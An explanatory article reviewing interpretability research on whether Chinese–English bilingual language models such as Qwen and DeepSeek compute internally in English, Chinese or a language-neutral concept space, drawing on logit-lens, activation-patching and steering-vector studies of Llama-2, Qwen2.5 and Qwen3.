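# The internal working language of Chinese–English bilingual language models

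## What would it mean for a model to work in one language internally?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers train Chinese–English models, such as Alibaba's Qwen family and the models of the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, on large amounts of both languages from the start, and the finished models answer fluently in either. Between input and output, the network computes with long lists of numbers. Researchers have asked whether the computation that answers a Chinese question runs through English, through Chinese, or through a representation that belongs to neither.

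Rait Piir's 2023 article for the Estonian news service ERR included the claim that a language model "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) quoted that line as typical of what many people assumed without evidence, and set out to test it on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They also worried that a model that routed everything through English might carry English grammar, metaphors or emotional associations into its answers in other languages. If models don't route everything through English, there must be another explanation for how they get good at languages that make up a tiny part of their training text.

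### From tokens to a prediction

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary: common words, fragments of words, single Chinese characters. Llama-2 has 32,000 of them. Each token becomes a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest model, 80 in the largest). A layer reads the vector at its own position and at all earlier positions, computes something from them, and adds the result:

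$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + \Delta_i^{(j)}$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $\Delta_i^{(j)}$ is what layer $j$ computes for that position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream because layers only add to it, and they call its value at a given layer a hidden state.

Words come back in only at the end. The unembedding matrix $U$ has one row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the last hidden state by this matrix, which gives each token a score, or logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

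$$z_t = u_t \cdot h_n^{(m)}, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

with $n$ the last position in the text and $m$ the last layer. The logit is a dot product, so it is large when the hidden state points in roughly the same direction as the token's row. This is the sense in which a hidden state can lie "close" to a word. Training pushes the final state towards the right word. It puts no such direct demand on the states in the middle, which may or may not resemble words of any language. The latent language of a model is the natural language, if any, to which those intermediate states lie closest.

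### Reading a hidden state with the logit lens

A hidden state has the same length $d$ at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the unembedding matrix too early. That is the whole of the logit lens. For a layer $j$ somewhere in the middle,

$$P_j(t) = \frac{e^{\,u_t \cdot h_n^{(j)}}}{\sum_s e^{\,u_s \cdot h_n^{(j)}}}$$

gives the probabilities the model would assign if its computation stopped there. (In practice the vector first goes through the same rescaling that the model applies before its real output.)

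To identify the language of each layer's prediction, Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word that belongs to only one language. In one task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" with 雪 (snow) and "montagne" with 山 (mountain). It then gives "fleur" and ends at the opening quotation mark for the Chinese translation, which should be 花 (flower). The prompt contains no English, so if the probability of "flower" rises in the middle layers, the English came from the model. In Llama-2 it does rise, before 花 overtakes it in the last few layers.

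The word has to be a single token in both languages, or the two probabilities are hard to compare. Wendler and colleagues found only 139 suitable Chinese words in Llama-2's vocabulary. The two probabilities also need not add up to one. In early layers, nearly all of the probability is on unrelated tokens, so the lens does not indicate either language.

Because the lens takes dot products with the rows of $U$, it cannot detect any part of the hidden state at right angles to all of them. That part adds nothing to any logit, but later layers can still use it. A state could mostly represent things that have no word, with a small component that happens to align with English. Some researchers instead use fitted lenses, which first transform the hidden state by a map estimated from a text corpus, but these have problems of their own.

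### Moving a hidden state between runs

Unlike the lens, which only observes the model, activation patching intervenes in its computation. A researcher runs the model on one text, called the donor run, and saves a hidden state. The researcher then runs the model on a second text, replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the output of the second run changes, the copied state carried information that the later layers use.

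Suppose the donor run is the prompt above, asking for "fleur" in Chinese. The receiving run has the same format but asks for "neige" in English, so that left alone it would produce "snow". The researcher copies the state at the last position, at layer $j$. Four outcomes are informative:

- "snow": the state at this layer did not yet settle anything, or later layers overwrote it by reading the rest of the receiving prompt again.
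- "flower": the state carried the meaning but left the choice of language to the receiving prompt.
- 雪: the state carried the instruction to answer in Chinese, and no meaning.
- 花: the state carried both, perhaps as a finished Chinese word.

Repeating this at every layer shows where meaning and language are fixed, and whether they are fixed at the same layer. A researcher can also take the donor from a Chinese, English or French prompt, or average the states of several prompts that express the same meaning in different languages.

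A negative result from patching is weak evidence. A vector patched in from another context may disrupt the computation and degrade the output for reasons unrelated to language. A specific change, such as "flower" in place of "snow", is much less likely to happen by accident.

### The rival answers

In the strict sense, a model pivots when it converts its input into some language, works in that language, and converts the result into the language of the answer. People do this explicitly when they translate a prompt into English before giving it to a model, which often improves the results. Chinese–English models might pivot on their own through English, through Chinese, or through whichever language the prompt is in. Or they might not pivot at all, and their middle layers might instead hold a language-neutral representation that is the same for "flower", "fleur" and 花. That representation could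 still be closer to one language's words than to another's.

| Answer | Lens on the middle layers | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| English pivot | English words lead, whatever the languages of prompt and answer | English donors work at least as well as any others; meanings that English words do not separate run together |
| Chinese pivot | Chinese words lead, even from an English prompt to an English answer | The same with Chinese donors and Chinese words |
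| Pivot through the input language | Chinese words for Chinese prompts, English for English, "fleur" for "fleur" | Donors work well only between prompts in the same language |
| Language-neutral space | No language leads consistently, or nothing readable appears | Donors from any language are interchangeable; the meaning moves and the receiving prompt sets the language |
| Neutral space nearer to one language's words | That language's words lead | As for a language-neutral space |

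The English pivot and the neutral space that leans towards English look identical through the lens. The exponential in the formula makes this worse by turning modest differences in closeness into large differences in probability. If a state scores 12 for "flower" and 9 for 花, it is fairly close to both words, yet the lens makes "flower" about 20 times as probable ($e^3 \approx 20$). We would expect the same plot whether the model works in English or the state encodes the idea of a flower and lies slightly nearer to the English row of the matrix.

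Patching can distinguish an English pivot from language-neutral concepts, though less cleanly than the table suggests. In the "fleur" and "neige" example, both accounts predict the output "flower", but they differ on how the choice of donor should affect the result. If the middle layers hold an English word, mixing in states from French or Chinese prompts should add nothing, whereas if they hold a neutral meaning, an average over several languages should work at least as well as a single donor, since whatever is peculiar to each language tends to cancel. Another test uses distinctions that a single English word doesn't make. Chinese, for example, has separate everyday words for an elder brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟). If the model had passed through the single word "brother", the copied state would not contain the information needed to choose between them. A defender of the pivot could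 reply that the model holds something like "younger brother" internally, but that is closer to a claim about concepts than about words.

Patching, however, cannot show whether a neutral space is closer to one language than another. That requires measuring how close the space is to each language's words, so both methods are needed.

The choice of prompt matters as much as the method. The "fleur" prompt cannot test whether a Chinese–English model pivots through Chinese, because the answer, 花, is itself Chinese. An early rise of 花 is equally consistent with a model that routes everything through Chinese and one that goes straight to its output. French-to-English and English-to-English prompts can separate the two, because a Chinese word in the middle layers would not be the answer and would therefore suggest a Chinese pivot.

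Wendler and colleagues described Llama-2's internal common language as a neutral space of concepts biased towards English. This makes English a pivot in a semantic sense rather than as a set of words. The answer may be different for Qwen, and it may also vary by layer and task.

### The languages a user can see

The latent language is easy to confuse with the language of the answer, which usually follows the prompt, and with the language of the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. The chain of thought consists of output tokens. Like the tokens of the answer, each has its own hidden states, which the model computes through all its layers before applying the unembedding matrix. A model could therefore write its reasoning in Chinese while the hidden states in its middle layers are closer to English, or the reverse.

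Experimenters can also choose the language in which a model writes its reasoning. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) gave models school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Each prompt included six worked examples with solutions all in English or all in Chinese, so that the model would write its own solution in that language. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 78.1% when it reasoned in Chinese and 74.8% in English, while Qwen3-32B did slightly better in English (87.7%) than in Chinese (86.4%). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from a family trained mostly on English, fell from 66.2% in English to 54.9% in Chinese. Both Qwen models can therefore reason in written Chinese with little or no loss of accuracy. The experiment did not examine hidden states, and a model could produce these results under any of the rival answers about its internal language.

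### Which models count as Chinese–English, and what their makers disclose

A Chinese–English model is one trained on large amounts of both languages from the beginning. This excludes Llama-2, which can produce Chinese but whose training text is 89.70% English and only 0.13% Chinese. It also excludes Llama models later adapted to Chinese. *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues, 2024) examined six open Chinese–English models from Chinese companies: Qwen1.5, Yi, DeepSeek LLM, InternLM2, XVERSE and Baichuan2. The companies' technical reports heavily emphasize Mandarin and English and do not specify which other languages the training text covers.

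A model's performance in a language is a poor guide to whether it works in that language internally. Wen-Yi and colleagues found that, among models with around 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the Chinese models were only slightly better than Llama 3 and the French model Mistral at predicting Mandarin sentences. The gap is wider for larger models on Chinese examination questions. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.1 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 89.2 on the Chinese benchmark C-Eval, while Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 72.5. All three scored between 84 and 88 on MMLU, a comparable test in English.

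The obvious next thing to know is the ratio of Chinese to English in the training text, and here the makers disclose little.

- **Qwen (2023).** Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen Technical Report*, describe up to 3 trillion tokens with "a significant portion of the data being in English and Chinese". Their data section gives no ratio.
- **Qwen2 (2024).** Alibaba's team reports 7 trillion tokens and about 30 languages in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024).
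- **Qwen2.5.** The total rises to as much as 18 trillion tokens, in a model that researchers describe as grounded "primarily in Chinese and English" in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). Takase and Honda name Qwen2.5's technical report among those that give no detailed statistics on the training text.
- **Qwen3 (2025).** The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 36 trillion tokens and 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 languages for Qwen2.5.
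- **DeepSeek-V3 (2024).** DeepSeek's researchers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, of which they say English and Chinese make up the majority. The data section gives no ratio between the two.

Developers can publish this figure. *YAYI 2* (2023), which describes another Chinese model, puts the Chinese share of that model's web text and other sources at 41.5%.

Takase and Honda provide an outside estimate of the language mix in Qwen's training data. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, prompted only with the start-of-text marker, then ran a language identifier over the output and used its language mix as a proxy for that of the training data. The output was 77.7% English and 16.2% Chinese for Qwen2.5 (nearly five to one), and 73.4% English and 22.8% Chinese for Qwen3 (about three to one). Their sample of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use,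 was 43.0% English and 4.1% Chinese.

These estimates are uncertain. Takase and Honda checked the method against Llama 2, whose language mix is public, and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 (1 would mean identical order). That supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages. They used small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and any program code in the output may have counted as English. But if the estimates are even roughly right, Qwen saw far more Chinese than Llama 2 did, and its training data was still unbalanced, with several times more English than Chinese. A lean towards English in its middle layers would therefore not be surprising.

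A second difference from Llama-2 is the vocabulary, which directly affects the lens. Bai and colleagues started from an existing OpenAI vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, for a total of about 152,000 tokens. A Chinese word that Llama-2 represents as several fragments can be a single token in Qwen, with its own row in the unembedding matrix that a hidden state can lie close to.

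Both families have released newer models since these reports. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 16 November 2026 without open weights, although earlier Qwen flagships had them (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company has promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. DeepSeek's current model is V4.1-Flash, released with its weights on 10 September (DeepSeek, 2026). It also handles requests for the older V4-Pro until a V4.1-Pro arrives. A minor update followed on 17 October, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

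The logit lens and patching both require a model's weights, so outside researchers cannot apply either to Qwen4-Max. They can get the weights of V4.1-Flash, but that model has a new encoder–decoder design that uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The logit lens was developed on models that send every token through the same stack of layers, so it may need to be adapted for V4.1-Flash.

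## What did studies of English-dominant Llama models find?

Llama-2 was trained on overwhelmingly English text, so it is a likely candidate if any model works in English internally. Only 2.6 billion of its two trillion training tokens are Chinese, but that is enough for it to translate simple words into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues ran the same experiments on all three sizes of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and their results prompted the question about Qwen and DeepSeek.

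### Three tasks with one right answer

The translation prompts all follow the "fleur" pattern, with the solved pairs drawn at random from the word list. For Chinese answers, the researchers pooled 353 prompts from German, French and Russian. In the repetition task, both sides of each pair are the same Chinese word, so the model only has to copy 花. In the slightly harder cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then has to fill in the missing word, 花, in a Chinese sentence describing something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

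At every layer, Wendler and colleagues treated the lens's probability for 花 as the probability of Chinese and its probability for "flower" as that of English. For words that can split into several tokens, they added up every token with which the word could begin:

$$P_j(\text{language } \ell) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P_j(t)$$

Here $w_\ell$ is the correct answer in language $\ell$. For "flower", the possible beginnings include "flow", "fl" and "f". This count fails when the English word and its translation start with the same letters, so the researchers dropped pairs such as "photograph" and "photographier". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, in addition to the 139 Chinese words.

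"Do Llamas Work in English?" avoided the tuned lens because that lens is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction from each earlier layer. It could therefore read a state close to "flower" as 花, hiding the signs of English in the earlier layers that the study was looking for.

### From noise to English to Chinese

On the translation and cloze tasks, all three model sizes showed the same pattern. Neither the English nor the Chinese word for the answer had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly before rising sharply over the last five layers. The English word also rose first when the answers were in German, French or Russian. A check on Mistral-7B, a model from outside the Llama family, found the same order.

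When Llama-2 translated from French to Chinese, the French word had zero probability at every layer. This is evidence against the model pivoting through the input language, at least at the last position of the prompt, the only position measured.

Wendler and colleagues also plotted the hidden states and answer words in two dimensions, placing a state near a word if the lens gave that word a high probability. For German-to-Chinese prompts in the 70B model, the states passed through a cluster of English words before a cluster of Chinese ones. A language-neutral concept of a flower would have no obvious reason to lie near the English word "mountain", so the middle states seem to carry a general lean towards English as well as the specific meaning. A later patching study fits this interpretation. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found a default English signal at layer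 13 of Llama-3.1-8B, one layer before the content, and the same order in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B.

### Token energy and the three phases

The lens reports which words a state favours, but not how much of the state has anything to do with words. To measure that, Wendler and colleagues introduced token energy. The simple idea would be to take the angle between the hidden state and the part of the space that the token vectors occupy. In Llama-2 this doesn't quite work, because the token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions of the 70B model. They do so unevenly, though: the first quarter of the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) accounts for half of the variance. So the researchers used an average over the whole vocabulary:

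$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

where $v$ is the number of tokens and $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. The numerator is the average squared alignment between the hidden state and the tokens, and the denominator is the same average among the tokens themselves. If $E$ is 1, the state lies as close to the tokens as a typical token does. If it is near 0, the state is almost at right angles to all of them, and hardly anything in it affects the immediate prediction.

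They combined this with entropy, which measures how spread out the lens's prediction is. With 32,000 tokens, entropy can reach about 15 bits. A value of 14 bits is as uncertain as an even bet across some 16,000 tokens, and 1 to 2 bits is like choosing between two and four. For translation into Chinese, the 70B model went through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
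|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

The formula gives the square of the energy, so an energy of 20% means that the average squared alignment is only 4% of what it is between tokens. At 30%, it is 9%.

Because of the lengths of the vectors, a small component of a hidden state is enough to produce an overwhelmingly English reading, so a state this far from the tokens can still predict "flower" with confidence. In the 70B model, a hidden state has a length of about 90 after rescaling, and a token vector has a length of about 1.5. A cosine of just 0.1 between them gives a logit of about 14, which makes that token close to a million times as likely as one at right angles to the state.

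### Why a lean towards English and not a translation

When Llama-2 translated "fleur" into 花, token energy stayed mostly flat until about layer 70 and jumped only when the prediction switched to Chinese. If the model had first translated "fleur" into "flower" and then started again from the English word, its hidden state would presumably have come to resemble an English word around layer 41, and token energy would have risen as "flower" appeared. Most of the state in layers 41–70 must therefore be something other than a word ready for output. Some of it has to encode the instruction to answer in Chinese, because the model outputs 花.

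Wendler and colleagues proposed that the early layers assemble tokens into words and larger units, the middle layers work in a concept space, and the last layers convert the concept into a word and discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token. English words rank highest in the middle layers because their vectors align better with the concept, which the researchers attributed to the model's overwhelmingly English training data.

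They illustrate this with a sphere that has all the tokens on its equator. Left and right stand for English and Chinese, front and back stand for the concept, and the vertical axis holds everything else, such as context. A state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every token, and the middle layers tilt it towards the concept. In this sketch, English tokens lie further along the concept axis than Chinese ones, so they score higher even though the state hasn't moved towards English as such. The final layers then rotate the state to the Chinese side.

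The argument makes translation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Token energy is an average over the vocabulary, so it can't show whether the small part of the state that aligns with "flower" is a by-product or something later layers depend on. A state that held an English word along with much unrelated context would also have low energy. Later patching experiments gave more direct support for shared concepts in Llama-2.

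### The exception for copied Chinese words

The one exception to the English-first order was Chinese on the repetition task, in which the model only had to copy a word. There, the probability of 花 rose at least as fast as that of "flower". For German, French and Russian, English still rose first on this task, although less markedly than on the others.

Wendler and colleagues argued that the detour through English seems weaker where a language has tokens of its own, and suggested that the vocabulary might be responsible. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. If the vocabulary is responsible, the detour should be weaker still in Qwen, which has many more Chinese words in its vocabulary than Llama-2.

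Their other results make this explanation doubtful. The same single-token Chinese words did go through English in the translation and cloze tasks, so being a single token was not enough to avoid the detour. It was not necessary either. When the researchers tested Estonian on the 7B model, only one of 99 words was a single token, yet Estonian overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task, much as Chinese had.

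The task probably matters more. A model can copy a word without processing its meaning, so it may not need the concept space. This doesn't explain the German, French and Russian results. For Chinese–English models, it is safer to predict that a large Chinese vocabulary won't by itself remove an English phase from tasks that depend on meaning.

### Which words pass through English in whole sentences?

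These tasks all ask for a single word, usually a noun. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) examined open-ended sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, using Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B, Gemma-2-27B and Aya-23-35B. The paper lists Chinese among the main training languages only for Aya-23, which was designed to be multilingual. For Mandarin, the other three models are therefore more comparable to Llama-2 than to Qwen.

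GPT-4o wrote the prompts around chosen words, from "money" and "cat" to "thermodynamics", and native speakers corrected them. Schut and colleagues used the logit lens to collect the English words decoded from a model's layers as it wrote each word of its continuation. GPT-4o picked the English word closest in meaning to the written word and graded the match from 1 to 5. If the grade was 4 or 5 (a close synonym or an exact translation), the researchers counted the written word as one the model had first chosen in English. They checked 100 of these judgments by hand.

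Words that carry much of a sentence's meaning tended to appear in English first. Grammatical words, such as prepositions and determiners, often did not, and Schut and colleagues concluded that models process them in the language of the prompt. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), a follow-up on one of the four models, puts the share of English at about 50% for Aya-23 and about 70% for Gemma-2-27B. Aya-23's lower share would be expected if a more even training mix weakens the lean toward English, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

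The scoring could explain part of the gap between kinds of words. "Money" has an obvious counterpart in Mandarin, but a Mandarin measure word, which goes between a number and a noun, often has no English counterpart for a judge to find. The result still adds to the Llama-2 findings. It suggests that the English phase has more to do with word meanings than with translating whole sentences into English before answering, which should have produced the English grammatical words as well.

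In another experiment, Schut and colleagues gave the models prompts about capital cities in two languages, blended the two sets of hidden states in varying proportions, and let the models finish. For most models, accuracy on the blend stayed between the accuracies in the two languages. If the models had represented Ottawa in unrelated ways in French and English, a blend should usually have produced neither answer. The blended states most often led to an answer in English. So the models seem to represent the fact in a common form across both languages, and to default to English when the language is unclear.

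### Does better steering from English show a pivot?

Schut and colleagues nevertheless disagreed with the idea of a neutral concept space, mainly because of their work with steering vectors. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states. A researcher can make one for love by subtracting the hidden states for sentences about hate from those for sentences about love. Adding this vector to the hidden states of an unrelated prompt pushes the model to write about love.

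Schut and colleagues computed topic vectors from sentences in each language and tried them on prompts in the others, using a second vector to keep the output in the intended language. They counted an attempt as successful if the continuation contained the target word and didn't collapse into repetition. English vectors worked better than vectors from the prompt's own language, and their success depended least on which layer was used. Schut and colleagues argued that vectors from every language should work equally well if the concept space were universal. Wu and colleagues, whose semantic hub hypothesis holds that models share representations of meaning across languages, had also found that English vectors worked as well as the target language's own or slightly better.

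That doesn't follow, because a steering vector is only an estimate from a limited set of sentences. It can be written as

$$v_\ell = s + r_\ell$$

where $s$ is the direction for the topic that all languages share and $r_\ell$ is whatever is peculiar to language $\ell$ or to the particular sentences. Even in a perfectly neutral space, the language with the smallest $r_\ell$ would give the best vector. English has advantages here that don't require a pivot. The models have read far more of it, and they split its words into fewer pieces: in Mixtral, the English test words averaged 1.31 tokens and the Mandarin ones 3.52.

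Averaging the topic vectors across languages can separate the estimation account from the English-pivot account, as averaging can in patching. Schut and colleagues found that topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If the parts that differ are unrelated to each other and equally large, each vector has a cosine of about 0.89 with the shared direction ($\sqrt{0.8}$), while the average of all five languages has a cosine of about 0.98. The average should therefore steer at least as well as the English vector if the estimation account is right, but worse if the model pivots through English.

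Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, made a similar comparison using figures of speech instead of topics. They subtracted the average hidden state for plain image captions from the average for metaphors, idioms, irony or sarcasm in the same language. They did this in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German, for two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct. They then gave each model a plain caption to continue, and another model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

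For each language, they compared its own vector with the average of the vectors from the other languages. The average did as well or better in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and language. English itself is the most telling case:

| English prompts | No steering | English vector | Average of the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.1% | 23.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% |

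The difference in Llama is small, but if the model works in English, a vector with no English in it should not match the English vector on English prompts. Liu and colleagues also removed from each language's vector the component along the average of the other languages' vectors. The remainder steered the model less well than the full vector in all 24 combinations, so much of the effect came from the shared component.

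Fluency in the source language doesn't determine how well a vector works either. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate of figurative language in the other languages by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for German vectors. Yet steering Bengali prompts with vectors from other languages had almost no effect. The example sentences may explain some of this, because image captions differ from figurative writing in genre and register as well as in literalness, and the vectors can capture all of these differences.

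The similarity between the two languages may also matter. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that an optimised steering vector transfers better between languages with more similar representations. A simple English pivot would not explain this pattern unless the pattern is due to closeness to English.

The tests on figures of speech used different models and a different kind of target from the topic experiments, so they don't overturn the finding that English topic vectors worked better. But they do weaken that finding as evidence that the models use English as a pivot. English vectors would have the same advantage if the languages shared one space and the English directions in it were estimated more accurately.

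Llama and Qwen may also differ in how they represent figurative Chinese. After Liu and colleagues removed the shared part from the Chinese vector, it still raised the rate on Chinese prompts in Qwen3-8B from 14.7% to 24.2%, compared with 28.0% for the full vector. Results for Qwen3-32B were similar. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reduced vector raised the rate only from 7.8% to 8.0%. Qwen may therefore have a direction for figurative Chinese that is partly separate from those for the other languages, but Llama is a poor comparison because even the full Chinese vector raised its rate only to 10.2%.

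## What does the logit lens show inside Qwen?

If Llama-2 leans towards English because of the makeup of its training text, Qwen should lean less towards English, because it was trained on far more Chinese. Researchers have applied the logit lens to several generations of Qwen, and their results appear to disagree. They report no English stage in Qwen1.5, a stage that depends on model size in Qwen2.5, and English through most of the layers in Qwen3. Chinese words also appear inside Qwen3 when both the question and the answer are in English. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the researchers counted.

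### No English stage in Qwen1.5?

The earliest and least substantial result comes from Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Getting More from Less* was mainly about a training method. They fine-tuned models to translate questions from a few languages into English, without showing them any answers, and found that the models then answered more accurately in many other languages too. They chose Mistral-7B as an English-dominant model and Qwen1.5, at 1.8, 4 and 14 billion parameters, as a model that is not English-dominant. They used the logit lens to see what the training had changed, and reported that Qwen1.5 had no English outputs in its intermediate layers.

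The paper reports its Qwen result in one sentence, without a plot, probabilities, the model size or the language of the prompts. All its plots show Mistral-7B labelling Amazon product reviews in Chinese, Japanese or Russian as positive or negative, in the same language as the review. In all three languages, the English label appeared before the final one, and almost none of the English probability went to the wrong label. This English stage grew after the researchers trained the model to translate Swahili and Hindi questions into English.

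If the researchers used the same reviews for Qwen1.5, "no English" could mean that a Chinese label appeared in the middle layers, which would fit a Chinese pivot. It could also mean that no readable label appeared until the last few layers, which would fit a language-neutral space. If the researchers tracked only the two labels, they could also have missed other English words in the middle layers.

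The fine-tuning results don't settle this either. Zhang and colleagues tried both English and Chinese as the language to translate into. Training on Swahili and Hindi questions raised the average accuracy of Qwen1.5-1.8B across 20 languages from 68.35% to 77.00% with Chinese as the target, and to 75.37% with English. The higher score with Chinese isn't clear evidence that Qwen1.5 tends to work in Chinese, because Mistral-7B also scored higher with Chinese (90.58%) than with English (90.21%).

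### Do larger Qwen2.5 models move away from English?

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested the 3B, 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks: Belebele (reading comprehension in 122 languages), mMMLU (exam questions in 15 languages) and mHellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text, in 10 languages). Each prompt gave a question and its lettered options and asked for the letter of the right answer.

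They read the hidden states at every fourth layer. Instead of following a single word, they scored the full text of the answer options, once in the language of the prompt and once in English translation. To score an option, they fed its tokens to the model one after another and combined the lens's probabilities for them, with an adjustment for length. They then compared the two languages:

$$R_j = \log \frac{P_j(\text{options in the prompt's language})}{P_j(\text{the same options in English})}$$

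When $R_j$ is above zero, layer $j$ favours the prompt's language, and when it is below zero, the layer favours English.

In the 3B model, the ratio was above zero in the early layers, fell below zero in the middle and rose again near the top, much like the English stage in Llama-2. In the 7B model, the prompt's language overtook English at layer 4 of 28, and in the 32B model at layer 40 of 64. Results for Google's Gemma 2 also varied with size. English led in the middle of the 2B and 9B models, but the prompt's language led from layer 22 in the 27B model. Lim and colleagues concluded that small models have to work in a shared space close to English, while large ones have enough parameters to work in each language separately.

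The 32B result differs less from Llama-2's than this conclusion suggests, because the prompt's language took the lead only after more than 60% of the layers. There are also three reasons to think the measure favours the prompt's language.

The prompt contains the options in its own language but not their English translations, so a model can raise its score for the prompt's language just by copying. In Llama-2, copying was also the only task where Chinese words didn't come after English ones.

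A ratio can also be large when both probabilities are tiny. In the first half of Llama-2's layers, the lens gave almost all of the probability to unrelated tokens, so a lead at layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B may mean very little. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that lens readings can be poorly calibrated in early layers and uses only the last ten layers.

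The third is how the vocabulary splits words. If it splits an option into six fragments, the first may be hard to predict, but each later one is easier once the model has seen those before it. A language that Qwen's vocabulary splits into many fragments could therefore get a high score even if the hidden states aren't especially close to it.

The prompts were the same for all three model sizes, so these biases don't by themselves explain why the 3B model leaned towards English and the 7B model didn't. But larger models may be better at copying, or start copying in earlier layers. Leaving the options out of the prompt would test this.

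### Does leaving English make answers less consistent?

Lim and colleagues studied latent language because models often answer the same question differently in different languages. To measure consistency, they ranked the answer options by the model's probabilities in each language and calculated the rank correlation between languages, where 1 means identical rankings. Qwen2.5-3B averaged only 0.28 on Belebele and about 0.42 on the other two sets. When it answered a Belebele question correctly in one language, it also answered correctly in another about 60% of the time. The larger models were more accurate, but their consistency improved little given their size.

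Lim and colleagues then checked whether languages with a higher $R_j$, averaged over the layers, were also less consistent with the others. These are the correlations between the two:

| Model | Belebele (122 languages) | mMMLU (15) | mHellaSwag (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

On Belebele and mMMLU, the link is weakest in the 32B model, where neither correlation is statistically significant. On mHellaSwag, the link is very strong at every model size, but it is measured across only ten languages.

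The correlation could mean that a model loses access to what it learned in English when it works in the prompt's own language, but it could also arise because the model had little training text in that language. Qwen does worse in such languages anyway, and its vocabulary probably splits their words into more fragments, which could raise $R_j$.

Steering gives somewhat better evidence. For each language, Lim and colleagues used 50 questions and their English versions to make a steering vector towards English. In Qwen2.5-3B, adding it made the answers more accurate and more consistent with the English ones. In the 32B model, on mMMLU and mHellaSwag, it could make the answers more consistent but less accurate.

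So the small model seems to do better when its states are closer to those for English prompts. This doesn't establish that it works in English words, because the vector may also reflect how well the model understood the questions in each language. If the 32B model performed much worse when its states moved away from English, we might have expected steering to help it too. Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger model had little room to improve, or that adding a single vector is too crude for its representations.

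### English through most of Qwen3

Qwen3, the next generation, looks much more English under the logit lens. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B MMLU exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They let each model write its response and took the lens's top token at every position and layer. They then joined each layer's tokens into words, ran a language identifier on the words and averaged its probabilities.

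In Qwen3-32B, English led from the early layers whatever the language of the prompt, and the prompt's language began to rise only after layer 55 of 64. Llama-2-70B had switched from English to Chinese at about the same relative depth, after layer 70 of 80. In Qwen3-8B, English led in most layers, and French was the only one of the five prompt languages to recover even partly, after layer 25.

The method doesn't find English in every model. In BLOOM-7.1B, an open multilingual model, the language identifier gave English a probability below 0.1 in every layer. The probabilities for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were between 0.4 and 1 in the first ten layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again after layer 20.

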